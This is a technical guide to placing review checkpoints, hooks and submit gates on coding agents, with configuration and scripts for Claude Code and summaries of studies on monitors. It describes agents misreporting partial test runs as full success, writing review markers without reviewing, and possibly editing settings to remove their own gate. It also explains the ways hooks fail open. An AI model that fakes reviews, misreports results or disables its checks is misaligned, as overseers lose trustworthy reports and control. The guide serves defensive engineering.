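Checks can also run in the background. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila et al., 2026) describes a monitor at Meta that inspects a coding agent's trace at fixed intervals. In a 15-day trial on live traffic, the monitor reduced failed tool calls, token use and the number of times engineers had to step in. The agent never waits for a review, but it may take several more steps in the wrong direction before the advice arrives.

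### Checks triggered by signs of trouble

A triggered check happens only when something suggests the run is going wrong. The simplest triggers are rules, such as checking after the agent repeats an action. Wang and colleagues tested LivePlan, a monitor that works this way, and found that 152 of 300 tasks still failed. In 35 of those failures, no rule had fired. The agent had changed the wrong code, made a faulty change or fixed only part of the bug, without any unusual pattern of actions.

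Rules can also trigger a check on runs that are merely difficult. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied rules for patterns such as repeated searches and skipped tests to 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The patterns were mainly useful as signs of difficulty across many runs. Repeated searching was the most stable pattern, so it is probably the best candidate for triggering a check, but it does not show that a particular run will fail.

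Another option is to trigger a check when the model seems unsure. Almeida, Dasari and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR conference, adapted a method called Situational Awareness Uncertainty Propagation (SAUP) for this purpose. It works in three stages:

1. At each step, the system estimates uncertainty from signals that the model's API provides.
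2. It weights the step by the type of action and carries the uncertainty forward, so that doubts can accumulate over the run.
3. When confidence is low, it has the model generate the step again.

They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 on SWE-Rebench, another benchmark of software tasks. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose by up to 15.6 percentage points, and runs took 1.2 to 3.0 times as long. Average uncertainty fell by 6% to 20%, but this is weaker evidence of improvement because a model can be confident and wrong.

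Evidence from simpler coding tasks points the other way. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) tested models that write a piece of code in one go. Regenerating the code when uncertainty was high lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 configurations, by about 3 to 10 points, and often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Regenerating it based on test results raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points on one benchmark and 8 to 20 on the other. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they estimated uncertainty differently and set different tasks. Together they suggest using uncertainty to decide when to run a test, and using the test result to decide whether to change the code.

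A model's confidence estimate is a poor trigger for a check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models estimated the chance of success 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through runs on 100 difficult coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% and then 17%, with declines in both successful and failed runs. A check triggered when the estimate drops below 50% would therefore tend to happen in the later part of a run whether or not anything was wrong. Across the three models and three time points, the chance that a successful run had a higher estimate than a failed one ranged from 49% to 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

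### The cost of checking too often

Every review adds text to the conversation that the model must process again on each later turn. A 500-token review after step 5 of a 50-step run adds about 22,500 input tokens over the remaining 45 steps. The longer conversation also causes the harness to shorten or summarise older messages sooner, and these may include the evidence for an earlier decision.

More checks also make a false alarm more likely. In the test by Zhao, Li and colleagues, the monitor wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the early excerpts from successful runs. If each check had that error rate and the checks were independent, a successful run would have a 6% to 9% chance of at least one false alarm with three checks, and 33% to 46% with 20. Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary, because agents in 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one error without a checkpoint.

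Interrupting a run can turn a success into a failure. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, express the effect on the success rate as

ΔSuccess = p · r − (1 − p) · d

where p is the share of tasks that fail without interruptions, r the share of those failures that interruptions turn into successes, and d the share of successes that they turn into failures. Interruptions help only if

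p > d / (r + d)

Data from Wang and colleagues give rough estimates of these numbers for a coding agent. In a preliminary test, GPT-5 mini failed 155 of 300 tasks without a monitor, so p was 52%. With a check every three steps, it solved 24% of those failed tasks, so r was 24%. It kept at least 88% of its earlier successes at every interval tested, so d was at most 12%. The threshold is then at most 33%, and the checks helped. With a check every 15 steps, r fell to 14% and the threshold could be as high as 45%. An agent that failed only 30% of its tasks could therefore lose more than it gained at either interval. These estimates are uncertain because some tasks would have changed outcome if the same agent had tried them again.

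Acting on accurate predictions of failure can still make an agent less successful. Vasudev and colleagues used a small model that was good at telling failing runs from successful ones. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of questions that required several facts, one agent's success rate fell by about 26 points, while another's barely changed.

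Another experiment interrupted an agent at random. Its success rate on the same questions was 57% without interruptions, 48% when it was interrupted at a fifth of the steps and 42% at half of them. Nearly all the harm on these questions came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the agent was often about to give a correct answer. The experiments did not include software tasks, and the standard warning was generic. Tailored feedback lowered the most sensitive agent's success rate further, from 37% to 25%, although more specific advice might do less damage in other settings.

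These results are compatible with checking early in a coding task, although an agent has little to review at the first step. Once it has explored the code, it has chosen a cause and a place for the fix, and it can check both against what it has read.

### Where to place the checks

The table applies this evidence to three kinds of task. Nobody has tested these schedules as a whole.

| Task | Planned checks | Extra check | Reason |
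|---|---|---|---|
| Short fix | After exploration and before submission | If the agent changes a file outside its plan | The run may end before a periodic check |
| Long refactoring | After exploration, after each stage, when a sub-agent finishes and before submission | If the same command or test fails twice | An error in the middle could affect many later edits |
| Task without tests | After exploration, after the first edit and before submission | If the agent makes a new assumption about the task or environment | A wrong result may produce no error message |

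For a short fix, it is better to time checks by events than by a count of steps. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, 23 of the Moatless failures came from runs that ended before the first inspection. Moatless can make several tool calls in one step, so a run with few steps may still contain a lot of work.

In a long refactoring, a stage should end when the code can run, such as after moving one module and updating everything that uses it. A check halfway through the move would find broken imports that the agent was about to fix. If the work has no natural stages, the agent can start by checking every five steps and lengthen the interval while the checks find nothing, or the harness can count edits instead of steps.

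When a task has no tests, the first check needs more care because later output is less likely to reveal a false assumption. The agent can list the assumptions its plan depends on and verify each one by running a command or reading a file. After the first edit, it can run a small example from the user's request. In the imaginary bug fix, calling `parse_duration("1h 30m")` directly would have shown at once that the function still failed.

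## Attaching the checks to the harness

Cemri and colleagues used hooks to start the checks in Claude Code, and written instructions plus a submit gate in SWE-agent. Neither setup needed a separate model for the review.

### From event to result in Claude Code

In Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook has three parts: an event, a matcher that filters when the hook applies, and a handler that does the work. In the imaginary bug fix, the edit to `cli.py` would pass through them as follows:

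1. The edit succeeds and the `PostToolUse` event fires. Claude Code describes the event in JSON, a structured text format. The description includes the tool's name, its arguments and result, and the location of the saved trace.
2. The matcher compares the tool's name, `Edit`, with the pattern `Edit|Write`. They match, so the hook goes ahead.
3. An optional condition, such as `Edit(*.py)`, limits the hook to Python files.
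4. The handler starts and receives the JSON.
5. The handler prints its result and exits. Claude Code puts any text meant for the model next to the tool's output, where the model reads it on its next turn.

A handler can be a shell command, a web request, a call to a connected tool, a prompt to a Claude model or a sub-agent. The first three can run ordinary code, so they suit external checks. A prompt handler makes one model call based on the hook's input. At the end of the imaginary run, that input would include the message "All tests pass" but not the test output, so the model would have little to check the claim against. A sub-agent can read files for up to 50 turns before it answers, but Anthropic calls this type experimental and recommends shell commands for production use.

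A shell command returns its decision through its exit code or through JSON. Exit code 0 means success, and 2 blocks the action if the event allows blocking. Any other code, including the usual Unix failure code 1, normally counts as a fault in the hook, and the action goes ahead. The Python test runner pytest exits with 1 when a test fails, so a hook that returns pytest's exit code unchanged doesn't block the action when a test fails.

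A hook can also miss actions because of its event or matcher. `PostToolUse` fires only after a tool call succeeds, and a test command that ends in an error triggers `PostToolUseFailure` instead. A checkpoint that should follow every test run needs both events. The failures matter more, because agents in failed runs often ignored error messages. The matcher `Edit|Write` misses files that the agent changes with a shell command. To catch those changes, a hook can run after every tool call and use Git to list the files that differ.

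### What four events allow

The table covers the events closest to AdaMAST's checkpoints in Claude Code.

| Event | When it fires | Useful input | What the hook can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PostToolUse` | A tool call succeeds | The tool's name, arguments and result | Add text for the model, replace the output it sees or end the run |
| `SubagentStop` | A sub-agent finishes | The sub-agent's type, last message and trace file | Keep the sub-agent working |
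| `TaskCompleted` | An agent marks an item on its task list as done | The item's title and, usually, its description | Keep the item open and tell the agent why |
| `Stop` | The main agent finishes responding | Its last message and any jobs still running in the background | Keep the agent working |

`PostToolUse` cannot undo anything because the tool has already run. A hook can return "block" at this point, but that only adds a reason next to the tool's output. To prevent an edit, a team needs `PreToolUse`, which fires before the tool runs and can refuse the call.

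If the model's answer in a prompt handler is negative at this event, however, Claude Code ends the agent's turn by default and shows the reason to the user. A checkpoint that should lead to a repair therefore needs `continueOnBlock`, which sends the reason back to the agent instead.

Feedback from a `SubagentStop` hook goes to the sub-agent, not the main agent. A team that wants the main agent to review a sub-agent's work can attach a `PostToolUse` hook to the `Agent` tool, which starts sub-agents. `SubagentStop` also fires for some of Claude Code's internal helpers, such as the one that suggests prompts. Naming the relevant sub-agents in the matcher avoids reviewing these helpers.

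`TaskCompleted` refers to an item on the agent's own task list, not to the user's whole request. It can also fire when a member of an agent team finishes a turn with items still in progress. An agent working alone without a task list would never trigger it, so a check that must happen before the run ends belongs on `Stop`.

`Stop` doesn't fire when the user interrupts the run. An API error triggers `StopFailure` instead, which cannot make the agent continue. `Stop` can fire while a test suite is still running in the background, so a hook should check the list of running jobs before it treats the tests as missing.

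Claude Code writes the trace file with a delay, so the file may lack the latest messages when a hook reads it. A script that searches the file for test commands could miss the most recent one. Recording each command with a hook as it runs, or rerunning the tests at the end, is safer.

Second, Claude Code lets a hook add at most 10,000 characters of text. If the text is longer, the model receives a file path and a preview of at most 2,000 characters, and isn't asked to read the rest. A list of 32 codes, like AdaMAST's, would have room for about 310 characters per code. That is enough for a name and a short definition, but examples of evidence may have to go in a separate file.

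### Preventing an endless loop

If a hook keeps the agent working until all tests pass, the agent could run forever when it cannot fix the failures. Claude Code provides two safeguards against this.

The input to a `Stop` hook includes a `stop_hook_active` field, which is true when a `Stop` hook has already made the agent continue. A script can check this field and let the agent finish if it is true. After eight continuations in a row, Claude Code overrides the next block and ends the turn.

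However, the count returns to zero whenever the agent calls a tool. The limit of eight therefore stops an agent that only answers with text, but not one that edits a file or runs a test after each refusal, even if its repairs keep failing. A hook that allows several repairs needs its own counter to limit them.

With a prompt handler, the model can also mark a condition as impossible if it judges that the agent can never meet it, and Claude Code then lets the turn end. Sub-agent handlers don't have this option.

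### A short configuration

The following settings add a review after each edit and a full test run before the agent stops. They go in `.claude/settings.json` in the project folder.

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [{
      "matcher": "Edit|Write",
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "command": "bash \"${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}\"/.claude/hooks/after-edit.sh"
      }]
    }],
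    "Stop": [{
      "hooks": [{
        "type": "command",
        "timeout": 900,
        "command": "bash \"${CLAUDE_PROJECT_DIR}\"/.claude/hooks/before-stop.sh"
      }]
    }]
  }
}
```

The first script, `after-edit.sh`, tells the agent that a review is due and where to find the list:

```bash
file=$(jq -r '.tool_input.file_path')
jq -n --arg f "$file" '{hookSpecificOutput: {
  hookEventName: "PostToolUse",
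  additionalContext: "\($f) has changed. A review against .claude/failure-modes.md is due."
}}'
```

The second, `before-stop.sh`, runs the tests and returns any failure to the agent:

```bash
input=$(cat)
[ "$(jq -r .stop_hook_active <<<"$input")" = true ] && exit 0
cd "$(git rev-parse --show-toplevel)" || exit 0
if ! log=$(python -m pytest -q 2>&1); then
  jq -n --arg log "$(tail -n 30 <<<"$log")" \
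    '{decision: "block", reason: "The full test suite fails:\n\($log)"}'
fi
```

The scripts run on macOS or Linux and need Git, pytest and `jq`, a program that reads and writes JSON. The project's standing instructions, in `CLAUDE.md`, should explain how to carry out the review. The reminder only states facts, because Anthropic warns that text resembling a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection (instructions planted by an outsider). Claude may then show the text to the user instead of acting on it.

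In the imaginary bug fix, the second script would run when the agent tried to finish, find the failure in `test_files.py` and send the agent back to work. It would detect that the fix is in the wrong file only if a test called `parse_duration` directly with a space in the text. The agent gets only one extra round, because `stop_hook_active` is true at its next attempt to stop and the script then lets it finish, even if the tests still fail.

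The script returns its decision as JSON because exit code 2 doesn't always keep the agent from stopping. If a `Stop` hook exits with code 2, prints nothing to standard output and sends an error about a missing file, Claude Code treats the hook itself as broken and lets the agent stop. The test in `test_files.py` fails because the program can't find a file with a space in its name, so its output may well contain "No such file or directory". If the hook sent this output as an error message with exit code 2, Claude Code could let the agent stop without fixing the bug.

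The `timeout` setting gives the tests 15 minutes instead of the default 10. When a command hook times out, Claude Code discards its output, so a test suite that exceeds the limit doesn't block anything.

### Other harnesses

Hooks on events with the same name can have different capabilities in different tools. In the first release of IBM Bob, another coding tool, hooks could not block at `PostToolUse` or `Stop`, so a `Stop` hook that acts as a gate in Claude Code would have been only advisory there. Before relying on a hook, a team should find out whether it can pass text to the model and whether it can refuse the action. A team can test this by setting up a hook that refuses once and seeing whether the agent continues.

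Some checks can work across harnesses. In *SKILLSENTRY*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) attached the same kind of checker to Claude Code and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They didn't need to change either agent's own code, because both have hooks that let the checker inspect a planned action, return a hint and stop the agent from finishing too early.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, uses the word "middleware" for hooks around model and tool calls. Trivedy (2026), in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering*, describes how the company improved its coding agent, deepagents-cli. In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided that it looked right and stopped. Two pieces of middleware addressed problems of this kind:

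- When the agent tries to finish, one reminds it to verify the work against the task description.
- The other counts edits to each file. After a set number, it suggests that the agent reconsider its approach. Some traces had contained ten or more small variations on the same failed idea.

The second measure is advice, and Trivedy notes that the agent may continue with its approach if it believes the approach is right. But the count doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so the warning arrives even if the agent hasn't noticed it is stuck.

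The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, or about 12 more of the 89 tasks. The model was GPT-5.2-Codex throughout, so the improvement came from the harness. The two checks' share of the improvement is unclear, because LangChain also rewrote the instructions, added information about the environment, warned the agent about time limits and adjusted how much reasoning the model did. The amount of reasoning alone could make a large difference. The agent scored 53.9% with the highest setting throughout, because it ran out of time, and 63.6% with the next setting down.

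LangChain also chose its changes by studying traces from Terminal-Bench and then reported the score on the same benchmark, so some of the gain may be specific to those tasks. The case supports trying a reminder before exit but does not give a reliable estimate of the benefit.

### Declared checkpoints and the submit gate

SWE-agent's three checkpoints are declared, meaning they exist only in the agent's instructions. The agent writes a marker after each one, and the submit gate checks for all three markers.

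The gate is easy to add to an existing harness because it only has to search the trace for a few pieces of text and return a message naming the missing checkpoint. An agent that forgot a review can then do it before submitting again.

However, a marker doesn't show that a real review took place. The agent could write "no problems found" without looking at anything. It could also write all three markers just before submission, after the best time for the first two reviews has passed. A gate that checks only for the markers will accept both cases.

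A stricter gate could require evidence that a program can compare with the trace:

| Marker | Evidence to require | What the gate can test |
|---|---|---|
| After exploration | The file the agent plans to change and the output that led to it | The marker comes before the first edit, and the output appears in the trace |
| After the first edits | The files changed so far | The list matches the changed files at that point |
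| Before submission | The last test command and its result | Both match the trace, and no edit came afterwards |

In the imaginary bug fix, the agent would have to state in the third marker that it ran only `tests/test_cli.py`. The gate could compare this with the required command and reject the submission. The first marker is harder to judge because a program can confirm that the agent correctly quoted the search result listing both files, but can't check the reasoning that could still lead it to choose `cli.py`.

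The gate also depends on the agent being able to respond. Once a run reaches its spending limit, the agent cannot complete a missing review, so the team has to decide whether to accept the patch, discard it or label it unreviewed.

The AdaMAST experiments don't show how much the gate contributes, because all the SWE-agent versions with reflection used the same setup. A separate test would need to compare instructions alone with the same instructions plus the gate.

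### Checking actions instead of markers

SkillSentry, the system by Lu and colleagues, tests whether the agent has taken the required actions. It works with skills, which are written procedures for a particular kind of task. For example, an agent using a skill for analysing economic data sometimes skipped the step that converts monthly and quarterly figures to the same frequency.

A model first turns the procedure into a list of steps, with the order they must follow. It then studies successful and failed runs to find the tool calls that usually belong to each step. During a new run, SkillSentry compares each planned action with this information:

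1. When the agent reaches a step, SkillSentry adds advice and warnings for that step.
2. If the agent tries to start a step too early, SkillSentry refuses the action and explains what is missing.
3. If an action resembles one from earlier failed runs, SkillSentry refuses it once and gives the reason. If the agent chooses the same action again, SkillSentry allows it.
4. When the agent tries to finish, a termination checker looks for any required step that is still incomplete. If it finds one, it refuses and asks the agent to plan again.

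The third rule is a useful compromise when the evidence is uncertain. An action that was involved in past failures may be right for the current task, and a permanent ban would then prevent a correct solution. A coding team could likewise refuse an edit outside the planned files once, ask for a reason and then let it through.

The termination checker is stricter than a marker because the agent must choose an action that matches the required step. But it identifies the action only by the tool and, where needed, the form of the command. If the pattern for "run the tests" is any command containing `pytest`, running `pytest` on `tests/test_cli.py` alone would satisfy it. The checker also matches the action before it runs, so a command that fails can still count. For tests, it is better to check the result as well, as the `Stop` script above does.

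Lu and colleagues tested the system on 15 skills, using two models with each of the two agents. The average success rate rose from 62.6% to 77.7%, and results varied less between repeated runs. They included only skills that every combination of model and agent had completed at least once in five attempts, so the experiment shows that such checks can make an agent more consistent at work it can already do. The tasks ranged from data analysis to software migration, and each had a known procedure. There is often no such procedure for fixing an unfamiliar bug. No comparison removed only the termination checker, so its share of the gain is unknown.

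If either of SkillSentry's checkers crashes, SkillSentry records the error and lets the agent act or finish, which is known as failing open. Claude Code does something similar at `Stop`. For other events, a setting can make Claude Code treat a broken hook as a refusal. The setting has no effect at `Stop`, because a refusal there would send the agent back to work on a problem it can't repair.

Failing open is sensible for a quality check, because a mistake in the checker should not block a good patch. But a mistyped file path could disable a final test for weeks without anyone noticing, because every run would appear normal. The harness should therefore record when a check did not run and show this to the user with the result. If a check protects against serious harm, such as deleting a production database, the harness should block the action when the check cannot run.

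### Instructions compared with enforcement

Hooks and gates take work to build and maintain, and plain instructions may be enough. In an experiment by Glenn Gillen, current models mostly followed the rules they were given. A team can therefore start with a clear instruction and read some traces to see how often the agent skips it.

The SkillSentry study also suggests that the information itself accounts for much of the improvement. Lu and colleagues compared their normal method with a version that put all the guidance in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives at the start. Delivering the guidance step by step raised the success rate by a further 5.8%. The system-prompt version would therefore have reached about 72% or 73%, depending on whether that figure means percentage points or a relative increase. Putting the guidance in the system prompt would thus account for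 roughly two-thirds of the total improvement. The comparison tests when the agent receives the guidance, so it doesn't isolate the effect of refusing an action.

But following instructions most of the time may not be enough when a run has several checks. If an agent follows each instruction 95% of the time, and the lapses are independent, it will complete all three checkpoints in only 86% of runs. Lapses may also be more common in long or difficult runs, where the checks matter most.

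During a long run, Claude Code summarises older messages, and a request the user made at the start may remain only in the summary. Claude Code loads `CLAUDE.md` again afterwards, so a rule about checkpoints is safer there than in the first message. A hook can also add a reminder when the rule applies.

A program can enforce only what it can recognise, so it can require a test run but not careful thought about the cause of a bug. A rule that is too narrow will also reject good work. For example, a gate that accepts only `pytest` would block an agent that correctly ran the tests through the project's own script. SkillSentry reduces this problem by relaxing rules that would have blocked actions seen in successful runs.

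A gate also needs protection from the agent it checks. Claude Code normally applies changes to its hook settings during a session, so an agent with permission to edit the settings file could remove the gate. An administrator can put the hook in managed settings, which a project's settings cannot disable. Anthropic recommends the permission system instead of a filtered hook for an absolute ban on a command, because the filter cannot always identify which commands a line of shell code will run.

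Cemri and colleagues packaged AdaMAST for Claude Code as a skill. Claude Code activates hooks defined in a skill only after the user or the model invokes that skill. Hooks in a settings file don't depend on this step, so a settings file is the better place for a check that must happen in every run.

For most coding tasks, the review of causes and design choices can stay in the instructions, with a hook to remind the agent when a review is due. Tests, required files and limits on changed files are better suited to a gate. If the agent reliably follows an instruction in the traces, the team can leave that instruction as it is and enforce only the rules the agent breaks.

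## Reviewing the recent trace

The result of a checkpoint depends on what material the agent reviews and how much evidence it needs before a code fires.

### Inputs and outputs

In the SWE-agent experiments, Cemri and colleagues had the agent write a structured summary at each checkpoint. It covered four things:

- **Recent actions**, which can reveal a skipped step.
- **The current diff**, meaning the lines changed so far, which may differ from what the agent planned.
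- **Recent tool output**, the only one of the four that comes directly from the environment.
- **Unresolved hypotheses**, meaning explanations the agent relies on but has not confirmed.

The original request is worth adding word for word, because a long run may have pushed it out of the context. Having the harness insert the diff and the last test output is also safer, because an agent that writes the whole summary can leave out the line that contradicts its conclusion. The recent trace should cover everything since the last checkpoint, plus any older error message the agent never explained.

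The review should list each failure code that applies, quote the evidence for it, and end with a decision to continue or repair. Cemri and colleagues used a similar format when they had GPT-5 judge finished Claude Code runs. GPT-5 returned "submit" or "revise" with a list of concerns, each with a code and a reason. They first removed the agent's reasoning from the trace, so GPT-5 judged only the actions, outputs and patch. An agent reviewing its own run cannot exclude its reasoning this way, because that reasoning is still in its context.

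Requiring quotations seems to make a review more accurate. On the traces that software engineers had labelled, the requirement raised the models' agreement with the engineers from a kappa of 0.500 to 0.563 when two of the four models had to report a failure area, and from 0.307 to 0.404 when three had to. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A program can also confirm that the quoted text appears in the trace, although it cannot judge whether the text supports the code.

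### One checkpoint in full

Imagine a second run of the `parse_duration` task. This time the agent discovers that `duration.py` imports its text pattern from `patterns.py`, and it corrects the pattern there. Before submission, the patch looks like this:

```diff
--- a/patterns.py
+++ b/patterns.py
-DURATION = re.compile(r"(?:(\d+)h)?(?:(\d+)m)?")
+DURATION = re.compile(r"(?:(\d+)h)?\s*(?:(\d+)m)?")
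--- a/tests/test_duration.py
+++ b/tests/test_duration.py
+def test_space_between_units():
+    assert parse_duration("1h 30m") == 5400
```

The added `\s*` allows spaces between the hours and the minutes. The agent reviews this material:

| Input | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | `parse_duration("1h 30m")` raises an error |
| Recent actions | Searched for `DURATION`, edited two files, ran one test file |
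| Tool output | The search found `DURATION` only in `patterns.py` and `duration.py`; `pytest tests/test_duration.py` printed "10 passed" |
| Unresolved hypothesis | No other code depends on the old pattern |
| Agent's conclusion | "The fix is complete and all tests pass" |

Two codes might apply. B.7, a partial test run reported as success, applies because the agent ran only one test file but claims that all tests pass.

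The agent also suspects B.3, an overbroad patch, because the bug report never mentions `patterns.py` and the file holds patterns for the whole library. To fire B.3, it would have to point to a changed line that the fix doesn't need. There is no such line, and the search shows that only `duration.py` uses this pattern. The agent therefore dismisses the suspicion and records the result:

```json
{
  "fired": [{
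    "code": "B.7",
    "claim": "all tests pass",
    "evidence": "pytest tests/test_duration.py: 10 passed"
  }],
  "dismissed": [{
    "code": "B.3",
    "suspicion": "patterns.py serves the whole library",
    "reason": "every changed line is part of the fix or its test"
  }],
  "decision": "repair"
}
```

The agent's repair is to run the full test suite, which also tests the unresolved hypothesis. It changes the code only if a test fails. If suspicion alone could trigger B.3, the agent might have moved the pattern to another file and risked breaking a working fix.

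### Why a model can miss its own mistakes

Early experiments gave good reason to doubt self-review. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, with no outside information. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. It rose instead to 97.5% when the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

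The models could not reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so each extra round could turn a right answer into a wrong one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reported that models had difficulty finding an error but could correct it when given its location.

Huang and colleagues also traced some earlier gains from self-correction to a poor first prompt. On one writing task, the review prompt contained requirements missing from the original instructions. When the instructions included those requirements from the start, the first answers scored 81.8% and the revised ones 75.1%. Before adding a checkpoint, a team should therefore make sure the task instructions include every rule the agent can follow from the start.

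The models in those experiments are now old, but later work has found related problems. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle the same error in their own output and in someone else's text. They often corrected it only in someone else's text, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5%. Making the models continue with a word such as "However" led them to correct more of their own errors, so they were able to correct errors they had otherwise left uncorrected.

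In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with code. Models wrote patches for SWE-bench tasks and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. When they gave the rating in a new conversation, a passing patch had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a failing one. That chance fell to 92% when they gave the rating later in the same conversation, and to 89% when they gave it in the same reply as the patch, mainly because they rated their incorrect patches too highly. More reasoning did not consistently help. An agent that reviews its own trace at a checkpoint is also judging its work in the same conversation that produced it.

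*Cross-Context Review* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing work in a separate session, but that may not be enough on hard tasks. Kaddour and colleagues gave finished patches from 100 difficult tasks to new agents, which could read the repository and used the same model as the agent that wrote the patch. The tasks needed changes to about four files on average. The reviewers' average estimates of success ranged from 61% to 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the patches succeeded. They rated a good patch above a bad one only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

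Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them less overconfident. With the ordinary prompt, they gave 72% of the failing patches at least a 70% chance of success. The bug-finding prompt reduced that share to 45%. One patch added a field to a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer put its chance of success at 85%, while the bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the field and estimated 25%. But the bug-finding prompt more than doubled the cost per patch, and with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad patches almost equally. It's therefore a good way to find possible bugs, but each one still needs to be confirmed with evidence.

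According to *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), revising without new information works much like generating the answer again. A checkpoint is more likely to help if it gives the agent something new, such as a test result or a forgotten line of the request. A list of failure codes adds knowledge from earlier runs, but it contains no evidence about the current patch.

### When a check never raises an alarm

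An agent that can repair a failure may still write checks that miss it. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) studied agents that write a program for a task, improve it over several rounds and then leave it to run without a model. Some of these programs also included checks, written by the agent, that could call the agent back. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a failure if the program kept less than half of its original performance.

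The checks written by Codex missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest and 55% in Kangaroo, both arcade games. They missed 64% in a task that adjusts the capacity of an online service, and 89% in AppWorld. They caught all eight failures in Craftax, a survival game. A few environmental changes caused many of the failures. After allowing for this, only the AppWorld rate is clearly above 50%.

Codex could usually repair these failures once someone called it, even without being told what had changed. Among failures that had raised no alarm, including failures in programs with no checks, it repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. Two weaker models rarely repaired failures in the online service, so better detection would have helped them much less.

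Many checks failed because they covered too little. In Seaquest, the player's submarine rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver increased the number on board. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached one, so rescues fell to zero and the check never ran. A simple alarm that went off when successes fell below half their normal number missed only 7% to 9% of failures in the two arcade games and the online service.

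Codex also missed fewer failures after Cao and colleagues told it that only a failed check would call it back, and had it write new programs. The share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero in AppWorld. Three open models given the same explanation in AppWorld still missed between 84% and 100% of failures.

These checks were fixed pieces of code, not reviews of a trace, so their miss rates don't apply directly to checkpoints. Codex did much better when it read the records afterwards. In Seaquest, it recognised 94% of the failures and wrongly reported a failure in 9% of the episodes with a harmless change.

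A list of failure codes can miss steps the agent skipped. For example, a code for ignored test failures doesn't apply if the agent never runs a test, so the list also needs a code for failing to run tests after the last edit. If no one else will look for these problems before the patch goes into use, the instructions should include that fact.

### Applying the list one code at a time

An experiment by Cemri and colleagues suggests that making an agent apply every failure code in turn, to avoid missing failures, can cause too many alarms. They gave two Qwen3.5 models a list of failure codes and records of finished attempts at TheoremQA problems, and asked whether each attempt had succeeded.

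The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes identified + share of failures identified) / 2

When the list was only included in the context, the models scored between 0.83 and 0.93. Their scores fell by 0.13 to 0.24 when they had to go through the list one code at a time and quote evidence before answering. For example, a model that correctly identifies 90% of the failures and 90% of the successes scores 0.90. If it identifies 95% of the failures but only 45% of the successes, its score falls to 0.70.

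The models had found real faults in the intermediate steps, but they predicted failure even when the attempt had ended with the right answer. They still ranked the attempts well, with an 87% to 92% chance of placing a successful attempt above a failed one. Going through the codes had mainly made the models too ready to predict failure.

At a checkpoint, the same tendency would lead an agent to repair work that was already correct. The agent should therefore ask whether the failure occurred and, separately, whether it would make the result wrong or mislead the user. It should make a repair only if both answers are yes. It can read the whole list without writing a verdict on every code.

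The result may not transfer to a coding agent checking its work during a run, because these models were predicting the outcomes of finished attempts at mathematics problems. An agent in the middle of a task can run a test to settle a doubt, and fixing a small fault may be worthwhile even if the task would have succeeded anyway. A direct experiment would compare the two ways of using the list at the same coding checkpoints and count how many working patches each one damaged.

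### Who should read the trace

In AdaMAST, the acting agent reviews its own work. This avoids a separate call, and the agent has a record of the alternatives it has already tried, but it tends to judge its work too leniently.

Meta's Wink uses a separate observer instead. Nanda and colleagues based its list of misbehaviours on sessions that engineers had disliked. They found at least one of these misbehaviours in about 29% of roughly 43,000 sessions. When the observer detects a problem, it adds specific advice to the agent's conversation. The table shows how often the agent then recovered.

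| Class | Examples | Recovery with one intervention | Recovery with several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | Ignoring instructions or making unrequested changes | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning problems | Repeating the same actions without progress | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool call failures | Using wrong arguments or ignoring errors | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| All classes | – | 90.9% | 79.1% |

A language model used the 15 steps after the advice to judge whether an agent had recovered. "Recovered" meant that the agent had stopped misbehaving and was making progress, but the final code could still be wrong. In a manual check, about 14% of the "recovered" verdicts were wrong. Some agents had already recovered before the advice arrived.

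A separate experiment gives a better idea of the advice's effect. The observer found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when it gave no advice and 15.1% when it did, a reduction of about a fifth.

In the 15-day trial, half of the traffic used Wink. Tool calls failed 5.07% of the time with it and 5.29% without it. Token use fell by 5.3%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. Running time fell by 4.3%, but this could be chance. The gains are modest but useful for a system that runs in the background, although the trial did not measure whether the code was correct.

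A separate observer also depends on the agent to follow its advice. Nanda and colleagues examined a sample of runs that had not recovered and found that the most common reason, at 37%, was that the agent had ignored the advice.

Another approach is to hide the original request from the reviewer for part of the review. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, built a system called RETRACE that does this after the agent has produced a patch:

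1. A model reads the request and the trace, but not the patch, and reconstructs the reasoning behind the intended fix.
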